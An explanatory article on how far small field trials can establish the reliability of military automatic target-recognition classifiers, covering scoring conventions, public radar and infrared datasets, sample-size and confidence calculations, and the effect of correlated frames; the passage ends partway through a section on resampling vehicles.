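# How far small field trials establish the reliability of target-recognition classifiers under changed conditions

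## What does a field trial of target recognition measure?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds and names objects of military interest in sensor images. The images come from radar, thermal cameras or ordinary video, and the objects are most often ground vehicles such as tanks, armoured personnel carriers and trucks. Early systems compared each image with stored templates or with predictions from a three-dimensional model. Today's recognisers are usually neural networks trained on labelled examples, and nobody can determine their reliability by inspecting them. Developers and armed forces instead rely on field trials, in which real sensors observe real objects of known identity and position, and testers count how often the recogniser is right.

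Most field trials are small, with a few vehicles at one or two sites over several days. A recogniser that does well in one may later be used on different vehicles, over different terrain and from different viewing angles. Whether its score still holds under those conditions depends first on what the trial measured.

### Finding, naming and keeping score

Recognition consists of two tasks, which testers usually score separately. Detection means establishing that a target is present and where it is, and classification means deciding what it is. Older radar papers often used "detection" only for a first quick sweep of the image. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for all of the finding and screening of candidates, and this usage is now common.

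A recogniser can name a target at different levels of detail. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, gives the usual three: classification into broad classes (tracked or wheeled), recognition of the type (a T-72 tank or an M109 howitzer), and identification of the individual vehicle (a T-72 with a particular serial number). Not every programme uses the terms this way. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions one in which a person on foot counted as "identified" once the system decided he was carrying a large weapon and not a piece of timber or a farm tool. An identification rate of 90% therefore means little without the list of labels the recogniser had to choose from.

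The basic measure of detection is the probability of detection, the number of targets correctly detected divided by the number of targets present. A recogniser that reports a target at every pixel would score 100%, so testers also count false alarms, which are reports that match no real target. False alarms are hard to express as a fraction because nobody can list all the places where one might have occurred. Testers usually state them per square kilometre for downward-looking sensors, and per frame, per hour or per square degree of view for other sensors. Most recognisers assign a strength to each detection, and a lower threshold finds more targets but also produces more false alarms, so the two figures should be reported together.

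Even these simple counts depend on conventions. Testers must decide how close a reported position must be to the true one, or how much two outlines must overlap, to count as a match. A rock in front of a video camera can produce 30 false alarms a second or only one, depending on the counting rule. Scorers usually count the same vehicle as a new target in each image where it appears, so a trial with ten vehicles can report thousands of targets. Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. According to the chapter, to confirm a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre, testers would need to know the true contents of an area nearly as large as Connecticut.

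The standard record of how well a recogniser names targets is the confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true type and one column for each reported type. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and the other cells show which types the recogniser mistakes for which. The overall rate of correct classification is the diagonal total divided by the grand total, so it depends on the mix of vehicles in the test. A recogniser that names 95% of tanks and 70% of trucks correctly scores 92.5% if the test has nine tanks to every truck, but 82.5% if it has equal numbers. Dudgeon sensibly recommends writing each cell as a ratio of counts, though many papers do not. Without the counts, 9 out of 10 and 900 out of 1,000 both appear as 0.90, and the reader can't tell how large the sample was.

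### Why one vehicle yields many different images

A synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft and records the echoes. Processing combines the echoes from a stretch of the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives fine detail by day or night and through cloud. Two angles describe the sensor's view of a vehicle. Azimuth is the horizontal angle between the vehicle's front and the direction to the sensor, and the depression angle is the angle of the sensor's line of sight below the horizontal.

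Dudgeon gives two main reasons why the radar image changes with these angles. The first is that the image is a flat projection of a solid object, so its shape changes when the vehicle turns or its turret rotates. The second is interference between waves reflected by surfaces within one resolution cell, the smallest patch the radar can distinguish. These waves reinforce or cancel each other, producing a pattern of bright and dark grains known as speckle. A change of a few degrees barely alters the outline but rearranges the speckle.

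A thermal infrared camera records the heat radiation that surfaces give off. A warm engine cover or exhaust stands out, while other parts of the same vehicle may be the same temperature as the ground behind them and not show up. The image therefore depends on which side of the vehicle faces the camera, the time of day, the sunshine and whether the engine has been running. With a fixed lens, doubling the distance also cuts the number of pixels on the target to about a quarter, and fine detail is lost first.

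### From the choice of vehicles to the score

The testers first list the types that the recogniser must name and the vehicles that will represent them. They choose a site, decide on the directions and distances of approach, and write a test plan. The plan can run to 100 pages, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, and covers matters from pass and fail criteria to the repair of ground that tanks have torn up. On the day, the crew sets out the vehicles and records their positions, their condition and the weather. The sensor then makes its passes, each of which is one approach to one vehicle and usually yields many frames.

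After the images are collected, analysts have to establish the truth for each one. A satellite positioning receiver on a vehicle gives its location but not which pixels show it, so analysts mark those by eye. They can make mistakes when exhaust heats the ground, dust hides a hull, or a bush covers half a turret. The chapter therefore calls the result expert opinion and prefers the term "confusion matrix" to "error matrix". Scorers may also exclude a vehicle that was out of range or mostly hidden, and they ignore calibration objects altogether. These exclusions can be reasonable, but they change the rate, so a reader needs to know about them.

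Data collection is the largest single development cost for many ATR systems. The costs include flight hours, air crew, fuel, hire of a military range, drivers and a ground crew. Foreign military vehicles are especially hard to obtain, since the testers must find an owner willing to rent them out, and there may be only one example of a type within reach. Delays are also expensive. The chapter's author recalls tests where dozens of people went home because one piece of equipment had broken.

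A recent Chinese radar collection shows how much work a field trial takes, even with civilian vehicles. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, report that eight people needed six months to acquire the data, and 14 labellers and two inspectors then spent about four months annotating it. With planning, vehicle and site hire, airspace applications and processing, the project took nearly two years. Because money was limited, they sampled azimuth every 5 degrees in the city but only every 30 in the other scenes, and put only 11 of their 40 vehicle types in woodland and on bare soil. Most flights took place between eight in the evening and two in the morning, in light wind and without rain, so the data include hardly any variation in weather despite covering many angles.

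### Operating conditions

Operating conditions are the state of the target, sensor and surroundings when an image is taken, including the viewing angle, the range, the site, the weather, whether hatches are open, and whether trees stand close by. Five vehicle types, twelve sectors of azimuth, four depression angles, three sites, and day or night make 1,440 combinations, and varying the turret position would add more. No trial covers all of these combinations, and a small one covers a few dozen.

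The vocabulary for this comes largely from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force ran in the 1990s. Standard operating conditions are test conditions close to those of training, and extended operating conditions deliberately depart from them. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists the departures relevant to the programme: changes in depression angle and in squint (how far forward or back the radar looks from its flight path), moved parts such as turrets, added or missing equipment, partial concealment, and differences between vehicles of one type. According to *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development* (He, Fu and Fu, 2023), developers train on part of the standard data, and evaluators withhold the extended data for the test. Ross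 and Mossing (1999), writing about the programme's evaluations, also emphasise the evaluators' independence.

Machine-learning researchers would call an extended test a case of distribution shift, meaning that the classifier is used under different conditions from those that produced the training or trial data. Liu and colleagues build both standard and extended tests from one collection of images, but the resulting accuracy figures measure very different things. Their standard test divides all the images at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, so the same vehicles in the same scenes appear in both sets. In one of the extended tests, they train the classifier only on images taken at a depression angle of 15 degrees and test it at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, where accuracy drops sharply.

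### Three public data sets

Much of the published evidence on changed conditions comes from a few collections. The best known is the public part of MSTAR, which Liu and colleagues estimate is still used in more than half of all studies of radar target recognition. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross describe its contents in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*. An airborne radar with a resolution of about 30 cm imaged the vehicles near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The set has ten types of vehicle, most of them Soviet-designed armour, and a metal test object called Slicy. The ten types comprise only 22 vehicles: eleven T-72 tanks, three BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles, and one of each of the other eight types. For those eight, no test on the public data can show whether a classifier recognises the type or only that one vehicle.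 Most images are from depression angles of 15 and 17 degrees, and only four of the vehicles appear at around 30 or 45 degrees.

Some publications give the size of MSTAR as 17,096 images and others as 14,557. Both totals are right. The smaller one counts only images of vehicles, and the larger one also includes the 2,539 images of Slicy in the tally by Wise and colleagues.

For infrared, researchers often use a collection distributed by DSIAC, an information centre of the US Department of Defense. Recognition studies commonly use its imagery of ten ground vehicles at ranges from 1 to 5 km. The Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate recorded this imagery with commercial cameras in the mid-wave infrared and visible bands. DSIAC's *ATR (Automated Target Recognition) Algorithm Development Image Database* lists foreign military vehicles, civilian vehicles and people among the targets,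 and supplies ground truth, weather records and calculated temperature differences between target and background. The collection is therefore useful for questions about range, for which the radar sets are of little use.

ATRNet-STAR is by far the largest of the three. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, from minicars to heavy trucks, at four depression angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) and in five scenes: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. A drone carried radars in two frequency bands. The published total of 194,324 images overstates the number of separate observations. It combines 97,375 images in ground range, where distances run along the ground, with 96,949 in slant range, where they run along the radar's line of sight, and the two sets show largely the same observations. The radar also recorded four combinations of transmitted and received polarisation (the orientation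 of the radio wave), and each counts as a separate image. Keeping only one combination leaves about 24,000 ground-range images, an eighth of the published total, which is still a large collection for the field.

### A small trial and three claims about it

The later arguments use an invented trial of ten vehicles, two of each of five types. The sensor makes three passes at each vehicle and records 200 frames per pass, for a total of 30 passes and 6,000 frames. The recogniser identifies the type correctly in 27 passes and 5,400 frames, which is 90% of each. Three of the passes are at a steep depression angle, and the recogniser is correct in all three.

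The testers can claim that the recogniser was right in 90% of passes in this trial. This is a count, so only a mistake in the labels or the scoring could make it false.

A stronger claim is that the classifier would be right about 90% of the time in further trials of the same kind. The 30 passes are then a sample, which may have been lucky or unlucky. Anyone making this claim also has to specify what "the same kind" includes. A further trial could use the same ten vehicles on another morning, or ten new vehicles of the same five types. The original trial is weaker evidence about new vehicles, because it included only two of each type.

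Buyers usually want a claim about new conditions, such as another site, another season, or a sensor angle that the trial did not include. More passes under the old conditions would sharpen the estimate for trials like this one but would not answer that question. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the measured rate as "not an unqualified prediction about the future", and says it predicts only to the extent that future data resemble the data already processed. The chapter applies the same warning to confidence bounds, the margins that statisticians put around a rate, which also hold only for the closed experiment that produced them. He and colleagues draw a similar line when they treat accuracy, robustness and extensibility (performance beyond the conditions of training) as separate properties, which even together capture only part of a recogniser's usefulness.

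The steep passes show how easily the claims can be confused. The classifier was correct in all three, but three passes can involve at most three of the ten vehicles. At least seven vehicles, and at least two of the five types, therefore never appeared at a steep angle.

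## How many trials does a reliability claim need?

The recogniser in the invented trial named the vehicle correctly in 27 of 30 passes. The numbers below assume that the passes are independent and come from the same conditions in which the recogniser will later work. Real trials rarely satisfy either assumption, because frames from one pass resemble each other too closely to count separately, and the conditions of use usually go beyond those of the test. The numbers are therefore the best that a trial of a given size can achieve.

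### The rates compatible with 27 out of 30

A recogniser with a true rate of 80% would get at least 27 of 30 passes right about one time in eight. One with a true rate of 97% would occasionally get 27 or fewer right. The exact binomial interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Testers find its lower end by reducing the assumed true rate until the chance of 27 or more correct passes falls to 2.5%, and its upper end by raising the assumed rate until the chance of 27 or fewer falls to 2.5%.

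For k correct passes out of n, the lower limit L and the upper limit U are the solutions of

Σ (n choose i) Lⁱ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summing from i = k to n,

Σ (n choose i) Uⁱ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summing from i = 0 to k,

where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i passes out of n, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 27 out of 30, the interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The 95% describes the method: if many testers ran such trials and calculated their intervals in this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

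For a score of 27 out of 30, the common shortcut based on the bell curve gives an interval of 79% to 101%, whose upper limit is impossible. The exact interval avoids this but is usually a little wider than necessary. A buyer who cares only about the lower limit can put the whole 5% error allowance on that side, which raises the limit to 76%. Even on favourable assumptions, this trial does not support a claim of 80% reliability. Ten times as many passes with the same success rate, 270 out of 300, would narrow the two-sided interval to about 86% to 93%.

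### Flawless trials, and trials with one mistake

The calculation becomes very simple when the recogniser makes no mistakes. If its true rate is R, it gets n passes in a row right with probability Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, testers need this probability to be no higher than 1 − C. Otherwise a recogniser that falls short of R could too easily have produced the perfect score. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

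n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

The table lists how many passes are needed for 95% confidence. The last two columns are calculated with the one-sided exact limit for one or two mistakes among the passes.

| Reliability claimed | Passes needed, no mistakes | Passes needed, one mistake | Passes needed, two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
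| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The number of passes in the flawless column is about 3 divided by the failure rate, so claiming a failure rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many passes. A claim of 99.9% reliability would need about 100 trials of 30 passes each, with no errors in any of them. One mistake increases the number of passes needed by nearly 60%. With three mistakes, as in the invented trial, a claim of 90% reliability would need 76 passes.

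A small test that allows no mistakes also often fails good recognisers. One with a true rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of completing 29 passes without a mistake, and one with a true rate of 99% has a 75% chance. Engineers call the risk of rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The 95% confidence level limits only the consumer's risk. A plan of 46 passes with one permitted mistake limits the consumer's risk to the same level and raises the 99% recogniser's chance of passing to 92%. Testers have to set the permitted number of mistakes before the trial, because setting it after seeing the results invalidates the stated confidence level.

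### False alarms

There is no fixed number of opportunities for a false alarm, so the binomial formula does not apply. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a given area if they happen independently at a constant rate. At a rate of λ false alarms per square kilometre, the chance of seeing none in an area A is e^(−λA). Setting this chance to 5% gives λ = −ln(0.05)/A, or roughly 3/A.

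If a classifier searches 100 square kilometres without a false alarm, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per square kilometre, at 95% confidence. One false alarm would raise that limit to 0.047. To support a claim of 0.001 per square kilometre, testers would have to search about 3,000 square kilometres without a false alarm. The Connecticut-sized area in *Definitions and Performance Measures* is several times larger than that, and a classifier with a rate of 0.001 would produce around ten false alarms there, enough to give a rough estimate of the rate as well as an upper limit.

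A precise estimate takes much more testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, gives a formula for rare events. To estimate a rate to within a fraction δ of its value at 95% confidence, testers must observe about (1.96/δ)² events, which is 96 events for a precision of 20%. A better recogniser therefore has to be tested over a larger area to reach the same precision. One that produces one false alarm per square kilometre would need 96 square kilometres of testing, and one that produces 0.001 would need 96,000.

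### When a trial finds no difference

Small trials often compare two conditions, such as open ground and ground near trees, and report that the recogniser did equally well in both. How much this means depends on the power of the comparison, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of passes needed in each condition is

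n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The usual two-sided test at the 5% level has z₁ = 1.96, and 80% power requires z₂ = 0.84. With these values, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 passes per condition, to tell 90% from 80%. Telling 90% from 85% takes nearly 700.

A trial with 30 passes per condition has just under a 20% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, even though such a fall would double the error rate. If the recogniser scores 27 out of 30 in the open and 24 out of 30 near trees, the difference is not statistically significant, but an approximate 95% interval for it runs from a gain of 8 percentage points near trees to a loss of 28. Reporting that interval is much more informative than reporting "no difference". The three correct steep passes in the invented trial are even weaker evidence, since the exact interval for the rate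 at that angle starts at 29%.

Testers who want to show that a new condition does no serious harm can use a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention as an option for cars. The testers first choose the largest loss they would accept, then try to rule out anything worse. If the true rate is 90% in both conditions and the largest acceptable loss is 10 percentage points, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 110 passes per condition for 80% power. Most small trials have far fewer. A trial with too few passes will usually fail to support the claim under this test, whereas the ordinary test would find no significant difference and so appear to support it.

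### What prior knowledge can save

All these calculations ignore anything known about the recogniser before the trial. Bayesian methods express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true rates, and update it with the trial results. With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, testers need 28 flawless passes instead of 29 for a 95% probability that the rate exceeds 90%. An informative prior can reduce the number much more. If testers count 20 flawless passes from an earlier trial as fully relevant, they need only 8 more. But this assumes that the earlier vehicles, site and software are equivalent to the new ones, and 8 passes provide little evidence of that.

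Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that classical confidence concerns how rarely an unreliable system would produce such a clean record, while Bayesian confidence is the probability that the system is reliable, given the prior and the record. They also warn that assessors specifying a complete prior distribution often choose a mathematically convenient curve that assumes more than they can justify. With few or no failures in the data, those assumptions can largely determine the answer.

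Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial belief, such as "we are 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 2%". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Write θ for the strength of the belief, ε for the failure rate it refers to, and p for the higher failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n flawless passes, the guaranteed confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than p is

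θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose assessors want 95% confidence that a recogniser is at least 90% reliable (p = 10%). If they start out 90% sure that its error rate is at most 2% (ε = 2%), they need 9 passes without an error. If they start out 80% sure, they need 19, and if they start out only 50% sure, they need 35, which is more than the 29 the classical rule requires.

After a single failure, the method can require more passes than the classical rule. It also needs a lower limit on the failure rate, since no real system is perfect. If that limit is 0.1%, the assessors who were 80% sure need 61 passes after one failure, compared with 46 under the classical rule. After a failure, the least favourable prior places their belief at a failure rate of 0.1%. One failure in a few dozen passes would be surprising at that rate, so it counts heavily against the belief.

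The reliability claim therefore depends on where the prior comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, the record of similar systems and the verification of simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops a car. A recogniser that only names vehicles may have no such subsystem, and its developers can't prove a neural network correct as they might a short program.

Failure records must also be detailed enough to support a reliability claim. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a classifier that decides whether a car's safety monitor should intervene. They compare logs that distinguish false alarms from misses with logs that record only that a failure occurred. Even when assessors use the coarser logs cautiously, they can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Testers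 in field trials should therefore record whether each error was a false alarm or a miss, which takes little extra effort.

### What early stopping can save

A fixed plan wastes passes when the answer is clear early, but stopping whenever the results look good raises the consumer's risk above its stated level. Suppose testers plan 29 flawless passes to support a claim of 90%. If one mistake occurs, they extend the trial to 46 passes and accept the recogniser if it makes no more. Each figure comes from the table above, but using both gives the recogniser two chances to be accepted. One with a true rate of exactly 90% is accepted at the first stage 4.7% of the time and at the second another 2.5%, so the consumer's risk is about 7%, not 5%. Further extensions would increase it again.

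Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, deals with this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. Suppose testers want to distinguish a good recogniser, with a true rate of 95%, from a poor one, with a true rate of 80%. After each pass they calculate how many times more likely the good one would be to produce the results so far. A correct answer multiplies this ratio by 1.19, and a mistake divides it by 4. If the testers tolerate a 5% risk of accepting the poor recogniser and a 10% risk of rejecting the good one, they accept when the ratio reaches 18 and reject when it falls to about 0.1. They can accept after 17 correct passes in a row. On average, the test takes about 25 passes for the good recogniser and fewer than 20 for the poor one, while a test with a fixed number of passes needs 44 to meet the same risk limits.

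Newer methods calculate a confidence sequence and don't require two specific rates. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that hold simultaneously at every stage with a stated probability, so the guarantee holds even when testers use the results to decide when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this method to the total probability of failure modes that testing has not yet revealed. Testing ends once the upper bound falls below a chosen threshold. The bound is wider than a fixed plan of the same length would give.

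Sequential testing also has practical drawbacks. Testers have to score each pass before deciding whether to run another, and establishing ground truth for a large collection can take months. They must book the range, crews and vehicles for the longest likely run, so stopping early may save less money than one would expect from the average number of passes. When good results end the trial, the observed success rate tends to be too high, so the final estimate needs a correction.

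### Failure rates too low to test

For claims of 90% or 95% reliability, the main obstacle to running more passes is money. For very rare failures, several well-known papers argue that no feasible amount of testing is enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA in 1993, considers a flight system whose failure probability must be no more than one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take more than a million years of testing on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

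They also considered extrapolating from debugging, and for six experimental programs they fitted a trend to the failure rate as programmers removed successive bugs. Even if the trend held exactly, finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no useful prior knowledge and sees a program run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of another failure-free run of the same length is therefore only 50%. Similarly, with a flat prior, 29 flawless passes give a 51% chance that the next 29 will also be flawless. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an observer who wants very high confidence after a short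 test must have had nearly that much confidence beforehand.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, counting each mile as one trial. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing a 20% improvement with 80% power would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries and reported crashes are more frequent than deaths, so a few million failure-free miles would suffice for injuries and fewer than two million for reported crashes.

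Some reliability claims about recognisers are practical to test, and others are not. Testers could check a 5% error rate with some effort. But if a buyer wants assurance that the recogniser will label an ambulance as an armoured personnel carrier no more than once in 10,000 passes, the zero-failure rule requires almost 30,000 passes with ambulances without that error, or about 1,000 trials of 30 passes each.

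One objection to the infeasibility argument came from Derek Jones, who asked on a system-safety mailing list why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20% would take 14 years instead of 400. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that RAND was asking whether to permit mass use at all, which must be decided before so large a fleet exists. The same answer applies to target recognisers, with the further difficulty that in ordinary use nobody sets out the vehicles to be recognised and records what they are.

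The benchmark is also open to dispute. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculates from data on fatal crashes that a few million miles would usually be enough to validate a "Vision Zero" objective with 95% confidence. However, his figure for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles, because fatal crashes are already so rare there. The disagreement is therefore partly about which safety record a new system has to beat, and a demanding benchmark still requires very large mileages.

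Another response is to combine several versions of a system, so that it fails only when most of them fail together. If the versions fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives an extremely low figure. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers would have to prove this independence, which takes as much testing as proving the low failure rate directly. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two recognisers that use different sensors could likewise fail together when a vehicle is half hidden by trees.

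Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in testing. For these systems, even extremely low failure rates are testable. The exception doesn't help a field trial of a recogniser, which is short of new passes with real vehicles. A fast computer can classify a large archive overnight, but it can't produce more passes.

The most substantial reply is that prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues agree that some reliability targets will remain out of reach, but they argue that strong evidence from design and verification can make others feasible to demonstrate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the necessary driving to a feasible amount. Ashmore, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues in *The Utility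 and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier argued that a good development record and a long flawless test support each other, but that together they raise confidence only modestly. After ten successful projects out of ten, an observer who began with no view should put the chance that the next one succeeds at only 11 in 12.

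The prior-knowledge reply has merit, but it relies more on the evidence gathered before the trial, which is often the weakest part of the case for a learned recogniser. The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, so developers who retrain a recogniser after a trial can't simply apply the trial score to the new version.

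## How many independent observations does a trial contain?

The invented trial's score of 90% can be reported as 27 correct passes out of 30 or as 5,400 correct frames out of 6,000. Treating the passes as independent gave a 95% interval from 73% to 98%. If the frames were independent, the 95% margin would be only 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 6,000), or 0.8 percentage points. Counting frames makes the score look far more precise, even though both counts come from the same ten vehicles.

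### Why frames repeat each other

In the DSIAC infrared videos, little changes from one frame to the next. According to Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi (2023), in *Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields*, each vehicle drove round a circle 100 m across while the camera recorded 30 frames a second for a minute. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed as 10 miles an hour, so the vehicle moved about 15 cm and turned about a sixth of a degree between frames. At 5 km, where the average target is 12 pixels wide and 4 high, this movement spans a fraction of a pixel, so a recogniser that gets one frame wrong will very probably get the next one wrong too.

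Radar speckle changes when the azimuth shifts by a few degrees, but the vehicle's hull, the equipment on it and the ground around it stay the same. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) treats images of one vehicle at neighbouring azimuths as near-duplicates.

Other causes of error last longer than a pass. A recogniser that relies on side skirts may fail in every pass at a tank that has lost one. A hot afternoon warms all the hulls, and the soil at a site affects every image taken there. Errors can therefore cluster by vehicle, day and site.

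Which of these to count as the unit of observation depends on the claim. For a claim about further passes at the same ten vehicles, each pass may count as one unit. For a claim about other vehicles of the same types, the trial has ten units, and for a claim about other sites it has as many units as sites, which is often one. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives a more general example, in which 1,000 rows of text data carried as much information as 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. In a field trial, frames that are nearly useless for judging how well the recogniser names a vehicle may still be useful for counting false alarms, if the sensor is sweeping over fresh ground.

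### The design effect

Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several people in each village. They measure it with the design effect, which Leslie Kish set out in 1965. This is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the observations were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the design effect to classifier scores.

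The formula takes two steps. Suppose a cluster contains m observations, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum is mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average,

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r],

and the factor in square brackets is the design effect. The correlation r is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

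In the invented trial, each vehicle supplies 600 frames. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 599 × 0.5 = 300.5, and the 6,000 frames carry about as much information as 20 independent observations. The margin of error grows by a factor of √300.5, from 0.8 points to about 13, and the exact binomial interval for 18 out of 20 runs from about 68% to 99%.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
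|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,000 | 89% to 91% |
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 858 | 88% to 92% |
| 0.1 | 60.9 | 99 | 82% to 95% |
| 0.5 | 300.5 | 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 1 | 600 | 10 | 55% to 99.7% |

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. With 200 frames per pass, a recogniser that got every frame right in 27 passes and every frame wrong in the rest would get exactly 5,400 frames right, which matches the scores. If the recogniser behaves like that, and passes at the same vehicle correlate at 0.25, the average correlation between two frames of one vehicle is almost exactly 0.5. Counting passes then gives the same number of independent observations as counting frames, since 30 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) is also 20.

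Collecting more frames of the same vehicles barely raises the effective sample size. If r is the correlation between observations in a cluster, the cluster's effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this limit for people's ratings of chatbots. With ten vehicles and r at 0.5, doubling the frame rate raises the total effective sample size from 19.97 to 19.98, and scoring only ten well-spaced frames of each vehicle would still leave it at about 18. Adding ten more vehicles would double it. Extra passes at the same vehicles help more than extra frames but less than new vehicles. If frames from different passes correlate at 0.25, going from one pass to two raises the effective sample size from 20 to 27, and no number of passes takes it above 40.

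The limit on the number of independent observations matters most for sites. If results within a site correlate at only 0.05, a trial at one site provides the equivalent of at most 20 independent observations for a claim about sites in general, even with hundreds of vehicles. Measuring that correlation requires at least two sites, so it can't be done in a one-site trial.

### Why ten vehicles give a poor estimate of r

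To estimate r, testers compare the variance in success rates between vehicles with the variance expected by chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this method for repeated judgements by language models, and it applies directly to field trials. With 600 independent frames per vehicle and an overall success rate of 90%, the variance expected by chance would be 0.9 × 0.1 / 600, or 0.00015. The observed variance divided by this number estimates the design effect.

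The estimate depends heavily on how the three failed passes were distributed among the vehicles. If they involved three different vehicles, the estimated design effect is about 173 and the trial is equivalent to 35 independent observations. If two of them involved the same vehicle, the design effect is about 337 and the trial is equivalent to 18. If all three involved the same vehicle, the design effect is 667, the trial is equivalent to 9 observations, and r is 1.1, which is impossible for a correlation. If three failures were scattered at random over the 30 passes, at least two would involve the same vehicle about one time in five, so chance alone could reduce the estimate from 35 observations to 18 or fewer.

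Even when measurements follow a bell curve, an estimate of 0.5 from ten vehicles has a 95% interval from about 0.32 to 0.77, so the effective sample size could be anywhere from 13 to 31.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* warns that pooling groups with different underlying rates overstates the design effect. A recogniser that is good at tanks and poor at trucks produces large differences between vehicles even if its error rate is the same for every truck. If the claim concerns a fixed mix of the five types, testers should compare vehicles within each type, but the invented trial gives them only five pairs.

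A flawless trial can't be used to estimate how many independent observations it contains, because every vehicle scores 100% and there is no variation to compare. Cautious testers can then count each vehicle as one observation. By the zero-failure rule, ten vehicles classified without error support a claim of only 74% reliability at 95% confidence, and a claim of 90% requires 29 vehicles, however often the sensor passes each one.

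### Resampling vehicles and fitting mixed models

Two common methods avoid choosing a value of r by hand. The first, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole vehicles. It draws ten vehicles at random from the ten in the trial, allowing repeats, and calculates the success rate over all the frames of each vehicle drawn. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of those rates.

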